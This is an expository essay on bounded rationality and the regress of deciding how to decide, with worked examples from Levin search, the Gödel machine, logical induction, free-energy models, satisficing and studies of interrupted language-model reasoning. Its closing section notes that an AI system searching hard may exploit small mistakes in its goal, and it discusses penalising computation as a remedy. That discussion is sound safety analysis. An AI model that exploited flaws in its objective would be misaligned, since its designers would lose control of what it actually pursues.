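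The algorithm spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. It looks for those that show that some other program always gives the same answers as the user's, within a stated time limit. Another 10% goes on calculating what these limits are for the input in question. The remaining 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for one step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a change to a better program at the start of a run if the search has found one. The total time is at most

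5*t* + *ds* + *c*,

where *t* is the proven time limit of any such program and *s* is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The numbers *c* and *d* depend on the program but not on the input.

The factor of 5 comes from the doubling and the 80% share. The first run long enough for a program that needs *t* steps lasts at most 2*t* steps, and all the runs up to and including that one total less than 4*t*. Since they get only 80% of the machine's time, they finish in less than 4*t*/0.8 = 5*t*.

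The number *c* includes the time spent searching through the proofs. If the shortest suitable proof is *L* bits long, Hutter's estimate of *c* is 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × *L*², multiplied by a further constant. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous". Even if the further constant is one, a proof of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, gives roughly 10³⁶ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 32 billion years, and real proofs that a program is correct are much longer than a dozen characters.

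Schmidhuber objects that the method ignores the time taken by proof search. The objection is fair as a description of the procedure, which spends 10% of its time on proofs whatever the size of the job, but the guarantee does include that time, in *c*. As the inputs grow, *c* becomes a smaller part of the total. In the example, though, the calculation itself would have to take around 10³⁶ steps before the search for proofs no longer made up most of the total.

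A designer could instead give 98% of the time to running programs and 1% to each of the other tasks, which reduces the factor from 5 to about 4.1 but makes *c* ten times as large. Which division is better depends on the length of a proof that nobody has found yet, so the designer can't tell beforehand.

### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that come with a proof, and it could not cover all programs. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and the improvement can be as large as one likes. The second program might need only 20 steps where the first needs a million, and 30 where the first needs a billion. A third program improves on the second by as much again, and the series never ends.

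The number of steps needed for a particular input still can't keep falling for ever, because each new program may be slower on a finite number of inputs, and that number can grow along the series. The programs also get longer, and no method can compute the whole series.

For these problems, the advice "find the fastest program and run it" is impossible to follow, even if the search required no computation. Bounded optimality avoids this difficulty because it compares only the finite number of programs that fit on one machine.

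### A machine that must prove each rewrite

Levin's and Hutter's procedures never change how they divide their time. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, the program that contains a full description of itself, partly to remove this restriction. It runs an ordinary problem-solving routine alongside a search for proofs, and it can rewrite both. It makes a rewrite only after proving that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the present program.

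If the machine continues searching, it may find a better rewrite later, so the comparison between switching and continuing includes the value of waiting. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns $10 an hour. It has found a rewrite that would earn $12 an hour but would delete the proof searcher. Switching now is worth $12,000. If another 200 hours of searching would lead to a rewrite that earns $13 an hour, waiting is worth 200 × 10 + 800 × 13 = $12,400, so the machine should wait. If the search would take 500 hours, waiting is worth only $11,500. The two choices are worth the same if it would take about 333 hours.

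To make the switch, the machine must prove that waiting would bring in less than $12,000. Schmidhuber argues that this may not require running the search to see what it would find, because the proof needs to show only which option is worth more, not exactly how much each is worth. Switching to a rewrite that doubles the speed of one part of the proof searcher and changes nothing else gives up almost nothing, so a short proof may be enough.

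According to Schmidhuber, the machine's utility function "takes into account computational costs of all actions including proof search". This is true of the comparison above, where every further hour of search is an hour at the lower wage. Schmidhuber also argues that the machine needs no separate metalevels, since a proof in favour of one rewrite already takes into account all the later rewrites it makes possible.

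However, the machine compares only the futures that it has proved something about. It begins searching because its designer built it to, and it keeps to the original division of time until it proves that another is better. If it spends half its time on the search and never finds a proof, it loses half of what it could have earned. A proof that it should stop searching may exist, but the machine would have to search for that proof as well.

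The first proof searcher is a version of Levin search that runs short proof-writing programs, so it has a large constant factor of its own. The machine can reduce this factor later, but only with a proof that the slow searcher has found. Schmidhuber accepts that each rewrite is the best one only relative to this initial searcher, and that the machine can make only the improvements that it can prove within its time and memory. The Gödel machine accounts for its search time, but the designer still decides whether and how it begins searching.

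### Prices for facts that nobody has computed

A Gödel machine changes nothing until it has found a proof, but someone betting on a remote digit of pi has to act without one. Hacking's proposal let such a person be uncertain about arithmetic but put few limits on the probabilities they could assign. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a market-based standard for those probabilities.

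The market sells a share in every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means the reasoner assigns the statement a probability of 30%. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a separate, slow process keeps proving theorems. The traders are programs that buy or sell shares in response to the prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

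By the older standard, the person who sold a $10 ticket on a digit of pi was irrational, however much computing an opponent needed to exploit the sale. Under the new standard, a person is irrational only if they can be exploited by an opponent who can find the right bets efficiently.

For example, suppose the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 6 cents for one remote digit after another. A trader can buy one share, wait until somebody has computed the digit, and then buy the next. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so the trader gains 4 cents a share on average, and the total gain grows without limit. A reasoner who kept this price would fail the test. If no efficient trader can tell which digits are more likely to be 7s, the price has to approach 10 cents. Each digit's price stays near 10 cents until there is time to compute the digit, and then moves to $1 or zero.

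Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. On day *n* it combines the first *n* traders in a fixed list and limits each one to a budget. Traders further down the list get less weight, much as longer programs get less time in Levin search. The algorithm then tries sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, however the unproved statements turn out. These gains total at most $1 over all days.

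The guarantee holds only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute, for every provable statement, a day by which its price is sure to be close to $1. Such a program would give a general method for deciding which statements are provable, and Church and Turing had shown that no such method exists.

The standard a logical inductor must meet doesn't take the algorithm's own running time into account. A logical inductor can assign a probability to "this program will finish within a million steps", the kind of estimate a bettor needs when it is unknown how long a computation will take. But it doesn't use these probabilities to decide what to compute next, and no one can direct it to concentrate on a single question. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a different program might manage the computing time and consult a logical inductor.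 The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

### Learning whose promises to believe

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to decisions. In their example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or bet on a very distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. If the agent can neither compute nor predict the digit, the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent should take the 0.6.

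They say no theory can tell an agent how best to spend, for instance, ten hours of computing time on any problem it might meet. They require only that an agent facing a long series of decisions learn to make them well. The agent consults a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. It also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get.

The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

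An auction can meet both conditions. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so a hypothesis that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*.

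Suppose hypothesis 1 always recommends the bet on pi and promises 0.7, while hypothesis 2 recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6. Once hypothesis 2 has enough to cover its bid, it breaks even every time it wins. Hypothesis 1 has to bid at least 0.6 to win and gets back 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. Its allowance over a million rounds is about 14.4, which covers roughly 144 such losses. The agent therefore loses about 14 units of reward out of 600,000 by testing the bad advice. The allowances for all hypotheses total less than 24, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by less than 0.000024 a round on average.

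Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in the long run, such an agent earns on average at least as much as any option that an efficient hypothesis can identify and whose payoff it can guarantee. The same is true of options whose payoffs are unpredictable to the agent but have a known average. So if an agent repeatedly chooses between a payoff equal to a remote binary digit and a certain amount that varies, it learns to bet on the digit when the amount is below 0.5 and to take the amount when it is above. The agent may still choose badly for any finite number of rounds, so the result doesn't help someone who faces the choice only once.

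The agent also has to be slower than the hypotheses it tests. If it were as fast as they are, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis as the standard requires. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the factor by which the agent is slower can grow arbitrarily slowly.

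This extra time is overhead, and the rewards do not account for it. Deducting it would not change the choice in the auction, because the agent runs all the active hypotheses in every round, whichever one wins.

However, a designer can bring other computations into the objective by offering them as options. Suppose the agent can also have the digit computed before it chooses, for a deduction of 0.1. Half the time the digit is 1 and the agent collects 1, and otherwise it takes the 0.6, so this option is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. The agent would learn to have the digit computed, and to do without the computation if the deduction rose above 0.2.

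## Information-theoretic bounded rationality: deliberation that may be interrupted

An agent can also ignore the cost of computation and think until something stops it. Ortega and colleagues, who reject metareasoning as a definition of what a limited agent should do, build their theory on this idea. Their agent tries to maximise ordinary utility until, at a moment it can't foresee, it runs out of resources and has to act on what it has found.

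Suppose a shopper is looking for the best bottle of wine in a shop that may close at any moment. The best bottle would be worth 10 to the shopper, but the shop closes when the best one found so far is worth 8. An observer who doesn't know that the shop closed might think the shopper chose to stop. If finding the better bottle would have taken further time and effort worth 3 to the shopper, stopping makes sense because 8 is more than 10 − 3, but the shopper never made this calculation.

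The formal version has a series of possible cost functions C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, in ascending order. The agent computes a series of answers, the *n*th of which maximises U − C*ₙ*. One of the cost functions is the true one, but the agent learns which only when it reaches the matching answer and has to stop. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, add that the agent is not allowed to reason about these costs, and that this is the fundamental difference from Russell's metareasoning.

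There is no regress, because the agent never tries to optimise U − C. But an observer who is free to set the costs can make any choice look optimal, even the worst bottle in the shop. Ortega and Lee acknowledge that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximises. Describing the agent as optimising U − C therefore rules out some choices only if the costs are set independently of the choice being described. Ortega and colleagues take them from a model of search.

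### The cost of a random search

In this model, the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If each draw hits with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average. For example, a town with ten streets of 20 houses each has 200 addresses, so someone who picks addresses at random needs 200 draws on average to find one particular house.

Ortega and colleagues require the cost of a search to depend only on *p*, without sudden jumps, and to be higher for smaller targets. They also require costs to add up. Finding the house should cost as much as finding the right street (*p* = 1/10) plus finding the right house within it (*p* = 1/20). So the cost function *f* must satisfy

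*f*(*pq*) = *f*(*p*) + *f*(*q*),

and the only functions that meet all these conditions are

*f*(*p*) = −(1/α) log *p*,

where α is any positive number. Since the average number of draws is 1/*p*, the cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

This result comes mostly from the requirement that the costs of the stages add up, and the numbers of draws don't. The two stages take 10 and 20 draws, but the whole search takes 200. If the target shrinks from one in a thousand to one in a million, the number of draws rises a thousandfold while the logarithmic cost doubles. The formula measures how much information it takes to specify the target.

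### The free-energy objective

Before deliberating, the agent would choose option *x* with probability Q(*x*), its prior. Suppose it draws options from the prior, accepts each with a probability A(*x*), and draws again if it rejects one. If *p* is the overall chance of accepting a draw, the agent ends up choosing *x* with probability P(*x*) = Q(*x*)A(*x*)/*p*. Taking logarithms and averaging over the final choice gives

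−log *p* = Σ P(*x*) × [−log A(*x*)] + Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)).

The left side is the logarithmic cost of the whole search. The first sum is the average difficulty of accepting the option chosen. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if deliberation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Ortega and colleagues then define an option's utility as minus its difficulty, apart from a constant and the factor 1/α. This reverses the usual order, in which utilities come first and choices follow. They defend it with an idea from economics, that people's tendencies to choose reveal what they prefer. Minimising the cost of the search is then the same as maximising

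F = Σ P(*x*)U(*x*) − (1/α) Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)),

which is expected utility minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They call F the free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. The probabilities that maximise it are

P(*x*) = Q(*x*)e^(αU(*x*))/Z,

where Z is the number that makes them add up to one.

The number α is the inverse temperature. The molecules of a hot gas spread over states of high and low energy, while those of a very cold gas settle into the lowest-energy state. Likewise, an agent with α near zero (hot) chooses much as it would have without thinking, and one with a very large α (cold) almost always chooses the best option. Each unit of information counts as a loss of 1/α units of utility.

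Take three options with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, equal prior probabilities and an inverse temperature of 2.

| Utility | Prior probability | e^(2U) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 1.00 | 9.0% |

The expected utility is 0.79. The final probabilities differ from the prior by 0.27 units of information, which carries a penalty of 0.13, so the free energy is about 0.65. Choosing at random carries no penalty and gives a free energy of 0.5. Always choosing the best option gives a utility of 1 but carries a penalty of 0.55, so at this inverse temperature its free energy is 0.45, lower than that of a random choice. If α rises to 10, the agent chooses the best option more than 99% of the time.

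### Choosing by accepting and rejecting

The agent doesn't have to calculate any of these probabilities. It can use a standard method called rejection sampling, which draws an option from the prior and accepts it with probability

e^(α(U(*x*) − U\*)),

where U\* is a target, ideally the highest utility available. If the agent rejects the option, it draws another. In the example, it always accepts the best option, accepts the middle one 37% of the time and the worst one 14% of the time. This takes two draws on average and produces exactly the probabilities in the table. It would still take two draws if there were a million options at each of the three utilities.

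The agent can tell whether an option is good enough without looking at the others, so it can also inspect many options at once and take any it accepts. The random order protects it against an opponent who might put all the good options at the end of the list.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the method on one million policies with equal prior probability. The utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, assigned to the policies at random. They ran the simulation 300 times for each inverse temperature α. As α increased, the number of policies inspected rose roughly in proportion, but utility rose by less and less. The table shows the averages that the formulas imply for these utilities.

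| Inverse temperature | Policies inspected | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.99 |

An agent that insisted on the very best policy would have to inspect all one million to gain the last 0.01.

To use the method, the agent must know roughly how good the best option is before searching. With α at 10 and a target of 1.2 instead of 1, the agent would inspect about 139 policies instead of 19, with no improvement in the result. If the target is too low, the agent is equally likely to accept any option above it.

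The algorithm is also a poor model of interrupted deliberation. The interrupted agent is supposed to know nothing about its limits, but the algorithm uses α every time it accepts or rejects a policy. It stops only when it accepts one, so an earlier interruption leaves it without an answer. With α at 10, it needs 85 draws for a 99% chance of having accepted a policy.

### Information is not running time

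The penalty in the free energy measures information, but the owner of a computer pays for running time. In the simulation, an agent that inspects 19 policies and takes the best has an average utility of 0.905, compared with 0.893 for rejection sampling with about the same number of inspections. It nevertheless has a slightly lower free energy at α = 10, because its choices are further from the prior. Developers use the same method, called best-of-N, to pick one of several answers from a language model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses it as an approximate form of rejection sampling.

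The two measures can be much further apart. Suppose an agent with a million equally likely options chooses the best one with probability 1% and otherwise chooses at random. Its choice distribution is only 0.08 units of information away from the prior, less than a third of the figure in the three-option example. But if the agent can find the best option only by drawing at random, it needs about a million draws in one case out of a hundred, or about 10,000 per decision on average.

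A more sophisticated stopping rule wouldn't help. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, studied methods that examine random draws one after another and decide when to stop based on the draws so far. They proved that the average number of draws is at least the largest value of P(*x*)/Q(*x*) across the options. That value is about 10,000 here and 2 in the three-option example, so rejection sampling was already as fast as possible there. The KL divergence averages the logarithms of these ratios, so a huge ratio for an option the agent rarely chooses hardly affects it.

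Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information costs and the time and memory a program needs. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, partly links the two. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving away from a reference model, as measured by the same KL divergence. The paper shows that limiting this divergence limits how much longer the model's reasoning can become. For example, if answers can have at most 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the divergence is at most 0.02, the average length can rise by at most 1,000 tokens. But this only limits length relative to the reference model, whose answers may already be long, and it doesn't measure the computation needed to find better probabilities.

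### What sets the inverse temperature

If the agent can choose α, it has another decision to make. Suppose each inspection in the simulation reduces utility by 0.001. The agent's net utility is then 0.43 when α is 1, 0.87 when α is 10 and 0.79 when α is 100. It is highest, at 0.91, when α is about 23. To find this setting, the agent would have to know how much each inspection reduces utility and how the utilities are distributed. The calculation would also reduce utility, by an amount that the 0.91 leaves out, so the regress would start again.

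Alternatively, something outside the agent sets α. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) starts with a fixed limit on how much information the agent can process, and α takes the value that meets that limit. In the three-option example, a limit of 0.27 units makes α equal to 2. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, write that the resources of deliberation are "neither known to, nor controllable by the decision-maker".

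This is a consistent answer to the regress, but it makes the theory a description of agents rather than advice for them. The theory can't help someone decide whether to think for another hour, because it takes the length of deliberation as given.

### Search without structure

Ortega and colleagues compare their problem to finding the longest straw in a large heap, where no method is better than testing straws at random until one is long enough. Most problems have more structure. If the person looking for a house can tell when they have found the right street, they need about 30 draws instead of 200. A route planner that repeatedly swaps stops also modifies its previous route instead of drawing a new one each time.

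The reply is that the theory is meant for very large, unstructured sets of options, and that the prior can contain whatever the agent already knows. An agent whose prior identifies the best option inspects no others. But the free energy doesn't include the cost of acquiring that prior. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats the information cost as one important case within a broader theory, in which deliberation consists of small steps that each reduce uncertainty.

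The KL divergence also does not account for how similar the options are. If someone nearly always sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and is equally unlikely to choose 21 or 30, switching to either carries the same penalty. If an option's prior probability is zero, the penalty for choosing it is infinite. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) therefore replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves and how far, so switching to 21 degrees carries a smaller penalty than switching to 30.

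Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, also treats the KL divergence as one possible penalty among several, and shows how an observer could measure the penalty from the agent's behaviour alone. The observer multiplies all the stakes by a factor between zero and one, watches what the agent chooses, and repeats this for other factors in that range. In the three-option example, the agent's choices are worth 0.5 on average when the factor is zero and 0.79 when it is one, measured by the original utilities. The average over all factors from zero to one is 0.65. The information cost is the difference between 0.79 and 0.65, which is 0.14.

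This partly answers the complaint that an observer can explain any choice by inventing a penalty, because the same penalty now has to fit the choices at every level of stakes. Ortega recovered the right curves for three simulated learners with three different penalties, and also applied the method to a small neural network. The method works only if the penalty stays the same while the stakes change.

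The paper does not single out any value of α as correct, and interprets different values as different degrees of caution. This interpretation rests on a result by Ortega and Lee that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent who makes the agent's favourite options worse. In the example, the opponent takes 0.35 from the best option and adds 0.15 and 0.65 to the others. All three are then worth 0.65, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Its average loss to the opponent is 0.13, the same as the information cost.

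Other researchers use the theory only to describe somebody else's choices. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) uses the free-energy rule to model the person an AI assistant is trying to help. The assistant is the observer, so it doesn't matter that the person never calculates the trade-off.

### Interrupting people and language models

Ortega and Stocker tested the theory on 30 people in an experiment much like the interruption model. In each puzzle, the participants set three circles to black or white so that the circles matched the pattern in each of six patches in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible settings was right. Each puzzle lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The participants didn't know which, but a signal appeared one second before the end.

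With less time, people relied more on the answers they gave most often overall. The fitted inverse temperature rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the time allowed. The model's average error was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 for a version without a prior, so habits mattered. The evidence about search is weaker, because the researchers fitted separate utilities for each person and puzzle, which makes a good fit easier, and because the participants had practised four of the five puzzles and may have learned to recognise them.

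A language model interrupted partway through its written reasoning can do worse than if it had done none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when its reasoning was cut off at half its normal length, compared with 53% when it did no written reasoning. Grok still solved 80–90% with only 30% of the normal length.

How the interruption happens probably matters too. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut the reasoning short and added a sentence saying that the model had enough information and would now give its final answer. With three quarters of the reasoning, the models lost almost no accuracy. With one quarter, they still solved nearly half of the problems they had solved with all of it, and they corrected some of their earlier mistakes.

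## Satisficing, heuristics and separate standards for acting and deciding

The interrupted agents of the information-theoretic approach try to maximise utility until something stops them. Herbert Simon's satisficer doesn't try to maximise anything. Thorstad gives the example of a traveller booking a hotel room for a conference. The traveller wants a price under $150, a distance of no more than five miles, a rating of three stars or better, and breakfast. The traveller looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. Suppose a website lists the rooms in this order:

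| Room | Price | Distance | Stars | Breakfast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 6 miles | 4 | Yes | Too far away |
| 2 | $165 | 1 mile | 4 | Yes | Too expensive |
| 3 | $90 | 2 miles | 3 | No | No breakfast |
| 4 | $149 | 4 miles | 3 | Yes | The traveller books it |
| 5 | $110 | 1 mile | 4 | Yes | The traveller never sees it |

If each room takes three minutes to check and the traveller's time is worth $20 an hour, this search costs $4. Checking all 200 rooms on the site would cost $200. Even if the best of them were worth $60 more than room 4, the traveller would be $136 better off stopping there.

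The method has some obvious limitations. It treats a price of $149 the same as a price of $1. It ignores anything that isn't on the list, so a generous rewards programme for room 1 would make no difference. It also doesn't let a strength make up for a weakness. Room 3 is $59 cheaper than room 4, enough to buy a very good breakfast, but the traveller rejects it because breakfast isn't included.

Weatherson (2024) argues in *Ties* that sensible people make most everyday choices in some such way. The cans of chickpeas on a supermarket shelf look alike, but one has a tiny dent and another a faded label, so one of them almost certainly has the highest expected utility. Finding out which one would take more effort than the improvement could be worth, so a sensible shopper takes any can that isn't visibly damaged. The same shopper opens a carton of eggs before buying it, because eggs sometimes crack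 and lifting the lid takes a second.

In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues found some evidence that people who always look for the best option are less satisfied with their choices and with their lives. Weatherson is cautious about this because a later study that classified people differently found no such effect.

### Where the standard comes from

The bicycle seller with a target price of $80 also stopped at the first good enough offer, but had calculated that target from the likely offers and the cost of advertising. Simon's satisficer starts with a standard from experience and adjusts it, lowering it when acceptable options turn out to be rare.

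The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to models like the seller's, in which people optimise under constraints, because they require more knowledge and calculation than the problem they replace. The seller can pick the best of several offers just by comparing them, but has to know how likely each offer is and do some algebra to find the best moment to stop looking. According to Weatherson, Gigerenzer and the economist Reinhard Selten are among the writers who conclude from the regress that a theory of optimisation can't consistently include the cost of thinking. They would rather find out by experiment how people deal with that cost.

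The criticism is convincing if the formula is supposed to describe what goes on in the seller's head. But the formula can also show how well a guess would do. If each offer costs $2 to attract, a seller with a target of *z* dollars makes, on average,

(100 + *z*)/2 − 200/(100 − *z*).

The seller makes $80 on average with the best target, or $75 after spending $5 to work it out. Any guess between $60 and $90 also makes at least $75. With a guess of $98, the seller needs 50 offers on average and loses a dollar overall. But a seller who starts at $98 and lowers the target by $5 after each refusal makes about $75. Gigerenzer is right that people can do without the calculation in this example, although we need the calculation to show that he is right.

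The social theorist Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that the way out of the regress is to stop deliberating at some level and act. He thought people could do this by satisficing, and that it would be fully rational. Thorstad replies that a satisficer also needs a standard, an order for looking at the options and a rule for adjusting the standard. People can, and often do, deliberate about all three. If the traveller had sorted the hotels by distance, the search would have ended at room 5, which is cheaper, closer and better than room 4. So perhaps the traveller should have deliberated about how to sort the hotels, and about how long to spend on that decision.

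This reply shows only that a satisficer can go on deliberating. The traveller may instead use the website's order and last year's budget. Thorstad accepts that people should make decisions at some level without further deliberation, but says that a solution to the regress has to argue for this. Satisficing alone doesn't provide that argument, because acting without deliberation may well lead to an unsatisfactory result.

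### What would make it rational to stop

Philosophers disagree about what the problem is. Smith (1991) gave *Deciding How to Decide* the subtitle "Is There a Regress Problem?" Lin asks instead why it is rational to stop where people do, and answers roughly that stopping is justified once further deliberation about how to decide no longer looks clearly better than taking an available action. The traveller doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, which would take another calculation.

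Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, reaches a similar view from a different problem. A person who is unsure which moral principle is right may also be unsure how to choose between principles, and so on. One existing proposal is to reason through these levels as far as one can. Harris imagines somebody on the way to an important presentation who sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up takes two seconds, a rate of $90 an hour, but also distracts them. Someone who stopped to reason about this as far as possible would arrive late, with little energy left for the presentation.

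Harris points out that people always face a forced choice between deciding now and deliberating further, so they should do the best they can at that moment, even if they would choose differently with more thought. An official setting climate policy should therefore deliberate for a long time, while a passer-by who sees a child drowning should act quickly.

Judging that more thought isn't worthwhile is still a judgement, however quickly a person makes it. Harris admits that someone who doubts the principle may start another regress, which the principle doesn't help with. Both Lin and Harris let people rely on how things look to them at the time, which takes little effort but can mislead them, as when a problem looks so easy that checking the answer seems pointless.

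### Good procedures and bad results

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

Thorstad argues that people who get this wrong may have been rational not to check. There is evidence that they know they might be wrong, but checking every quick answer takes effort. Suppose a check takes 10 cents' worth of effort, a mistake loses $1, and one quick answer in 20 is wrong. Each check then prevents an average loss of only 5 cents, so it is better not to check. Someone who follows this policy and bets a dollar that the ball costs 10 cents will lose the dollar, even though the policy was sensible.

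It sometimes seems rational to act irrationally, as Frank Knight wrote in 1921. This is the second of the two paradoxes in Thorstad's title; the first is the regress. The hotel booking is another example. The traveller saw room 1, turned it down for being a mile too far away, and paid $49 more for a worse room. A traveller shown both rooms side by side would probably want to change the booking.

One response is to weaken the standard, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. Room 4 is good enough, so the paradox disappears. The philosopher Michael Slote defended a view of this kind, but his view also allows a home-seller to refuse a higher price that brings no extra delay or risk, just because the lower one is satisfactory. It is hard to see why refusing the extra money would be rational. People who learn that they have made such a mistake also tend to withdraw their answer instead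 of defending it as good enough.

Simon preferred to judge an action by the deliberation behind it, and most researchers on bounded rationality have followed him. On this view, if satisficing was a rational way to choose a hotel, booking room 4 was rational too. Thorstad objects that we then cannot say what went wrong in the bat-and-ball problem, because if the decision not to check was rational, the reasoning that followed and the losing bet must also count as rational.

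Thorstad's own proposal, level separation, applies a maximising standard directly at each level. Booking a room is rational only if no other room has a higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational only if no other way of choosing does, counting the effort of choosing against each. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally but booked irrationally. Knight's remark then means only that a rational procedure sometimes leads to an irrational action, which isn't a contradiction.

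The distinction between deciding rationally and acting rationally can matter to other people. Thorstad describes a mother who is preoccupied with work, food and bills, borrows more than she can repay, and is evicted with her family. She divided her attention sensibly, but the loan was a mistake. Someone who believes that society owes housing only to people who didn't lose their homes through irrational choices has to decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she divided her attention. Thorstad also says that her family could blame her for the loan, and infers that taking it was irrational. This argument is less convincing, since they could regret the loan without blaming her, especially if she had no attention to spare.

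### Whether separate standards end the regress

According to Thorstad, people face decision problems at several levels, such as how to act, how to deliberate and how to control their deliberation. Each problem has its own solution, so no single plan has to solve them all. At the twelfth level, the best solution may be to do nothing, because any deliberation there would take too much effort. People probably face only the first few levels, since they can't respond to considerations from higher ones. They also don't need a theory of their own thinking to manage it, because feeling unsure about an answer is often a sufficient guide.

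Level separation deals with one form of the regress argument. Mongin required a principle of decision to give the same choice at every level, so a series of choices that never settled counted against optimisation. Under level separation, the choices can differ from level to level without incoherence.

Having separate standards for acting and deciding doesn't tell anyone when to stop deliberating. Suppose a manager spends an hour comparing two ways of drawing up a budget and picks the better one, which saves $50. If the hour was worth $80, the manager chose the right method, but the comparison wasn't worth making. The manager needed to know that before starting, and working it out would also have taken time. Thorstad ends the series of decisions about how to decide by claiming that people can't act on its higher levels. That claim is plausible, but it would end the series whichever standard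 people applied. Thorstad also allows that some philosophers may think people face infinitely many levels.

Weatherson argues that a person is rational if they follow the best procedure given their limits, even if they haven't worked out that it is the best. A shopper doesn't have to spend an afternoon planning how carefully to check each kind of food, and only has to shop as such a plan would recommend. Weatherson defends this by comparing limits on thinking with limits on information. Economists ask people to make the best choice given what they know, without first solving the problem of how to choose when they are unsure what they know. Economists can treat limits on computation in the same way.

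The comparison is a good reason to stop the theory after one level. But Weatherson's standard, like bounded optimality, lets an observer tell good procedures from bad ones without giving the person using them much help in finding a good one.

### The outermost procedure

An agent could keep looking for better procedures until its resources ran out. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *embedded self justification or something like that*, describes an agent that finds a faster way to make its decisions. It then builds a procedure for deciding when to look for such improvements, and another for improving that one. The agent is still working on procedures several levels up when "a dumb and fast predator" eats it.

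The post compares this to a business that reviews its projects and also reviews how it conducts those reviews. The reviewing has to stop somewhere, so nobody examines the last procedure, even though the business relies on it to justify all the others. The agent should therefore trust its outermost procedure least.

Readers on the forum LessWrong suggested several ways to end the regress. One commented that extra levels bring smaller and smaller improvements while the computation they need multiplies. If each level tries ten versions of the level below, three levels take 1,000 trials and six take a million. The same reader conceded that the shrinking improvements are an assumption based on experience that nobody can prove. Another suggested a layer of code that improves itself as well as the layer below, which would turn the series into a loop. But someone must choose the first version of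 the loop without using the loop, just as someone must choose the Gödel machine's initial proof searcher without using the machine.

The blogger objected that checking quick decisions afterwards creates a growing backlog. If a quick judgement takes one second and justifying it takes ten, an hour of quick judgements leaves ten hours of checking. The backlog grows only if every use of a rule needs its own check. The engineer who designed the letter sorter tested each rule once, for use on any number of letters.

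The blogger's underlying concern was with judging advanced AI systems. Even if such a system can't assess its own outermost procedure in some particular way, it doesn't follow that people, who are less powerful, can't either. People can test the system from outside, with more time than it has when it makes a decision and on problems whose answers they already know. Their tests will rest on methods they haven't fully examined, but those methods needn't have the same faults as the system's.

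### Charging an agent for its thinking

A program's thinking is a physical process on a chip, so a designer can penalise it in the program's goal. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, another forum post, asks whether this would make AI systems behave more mildly. Designers are likely to make small mistakes in a system's goal, and a system that searches hard enough may find strategies that exploit those mistakes. A penalty on searching should make the system stop sooner.

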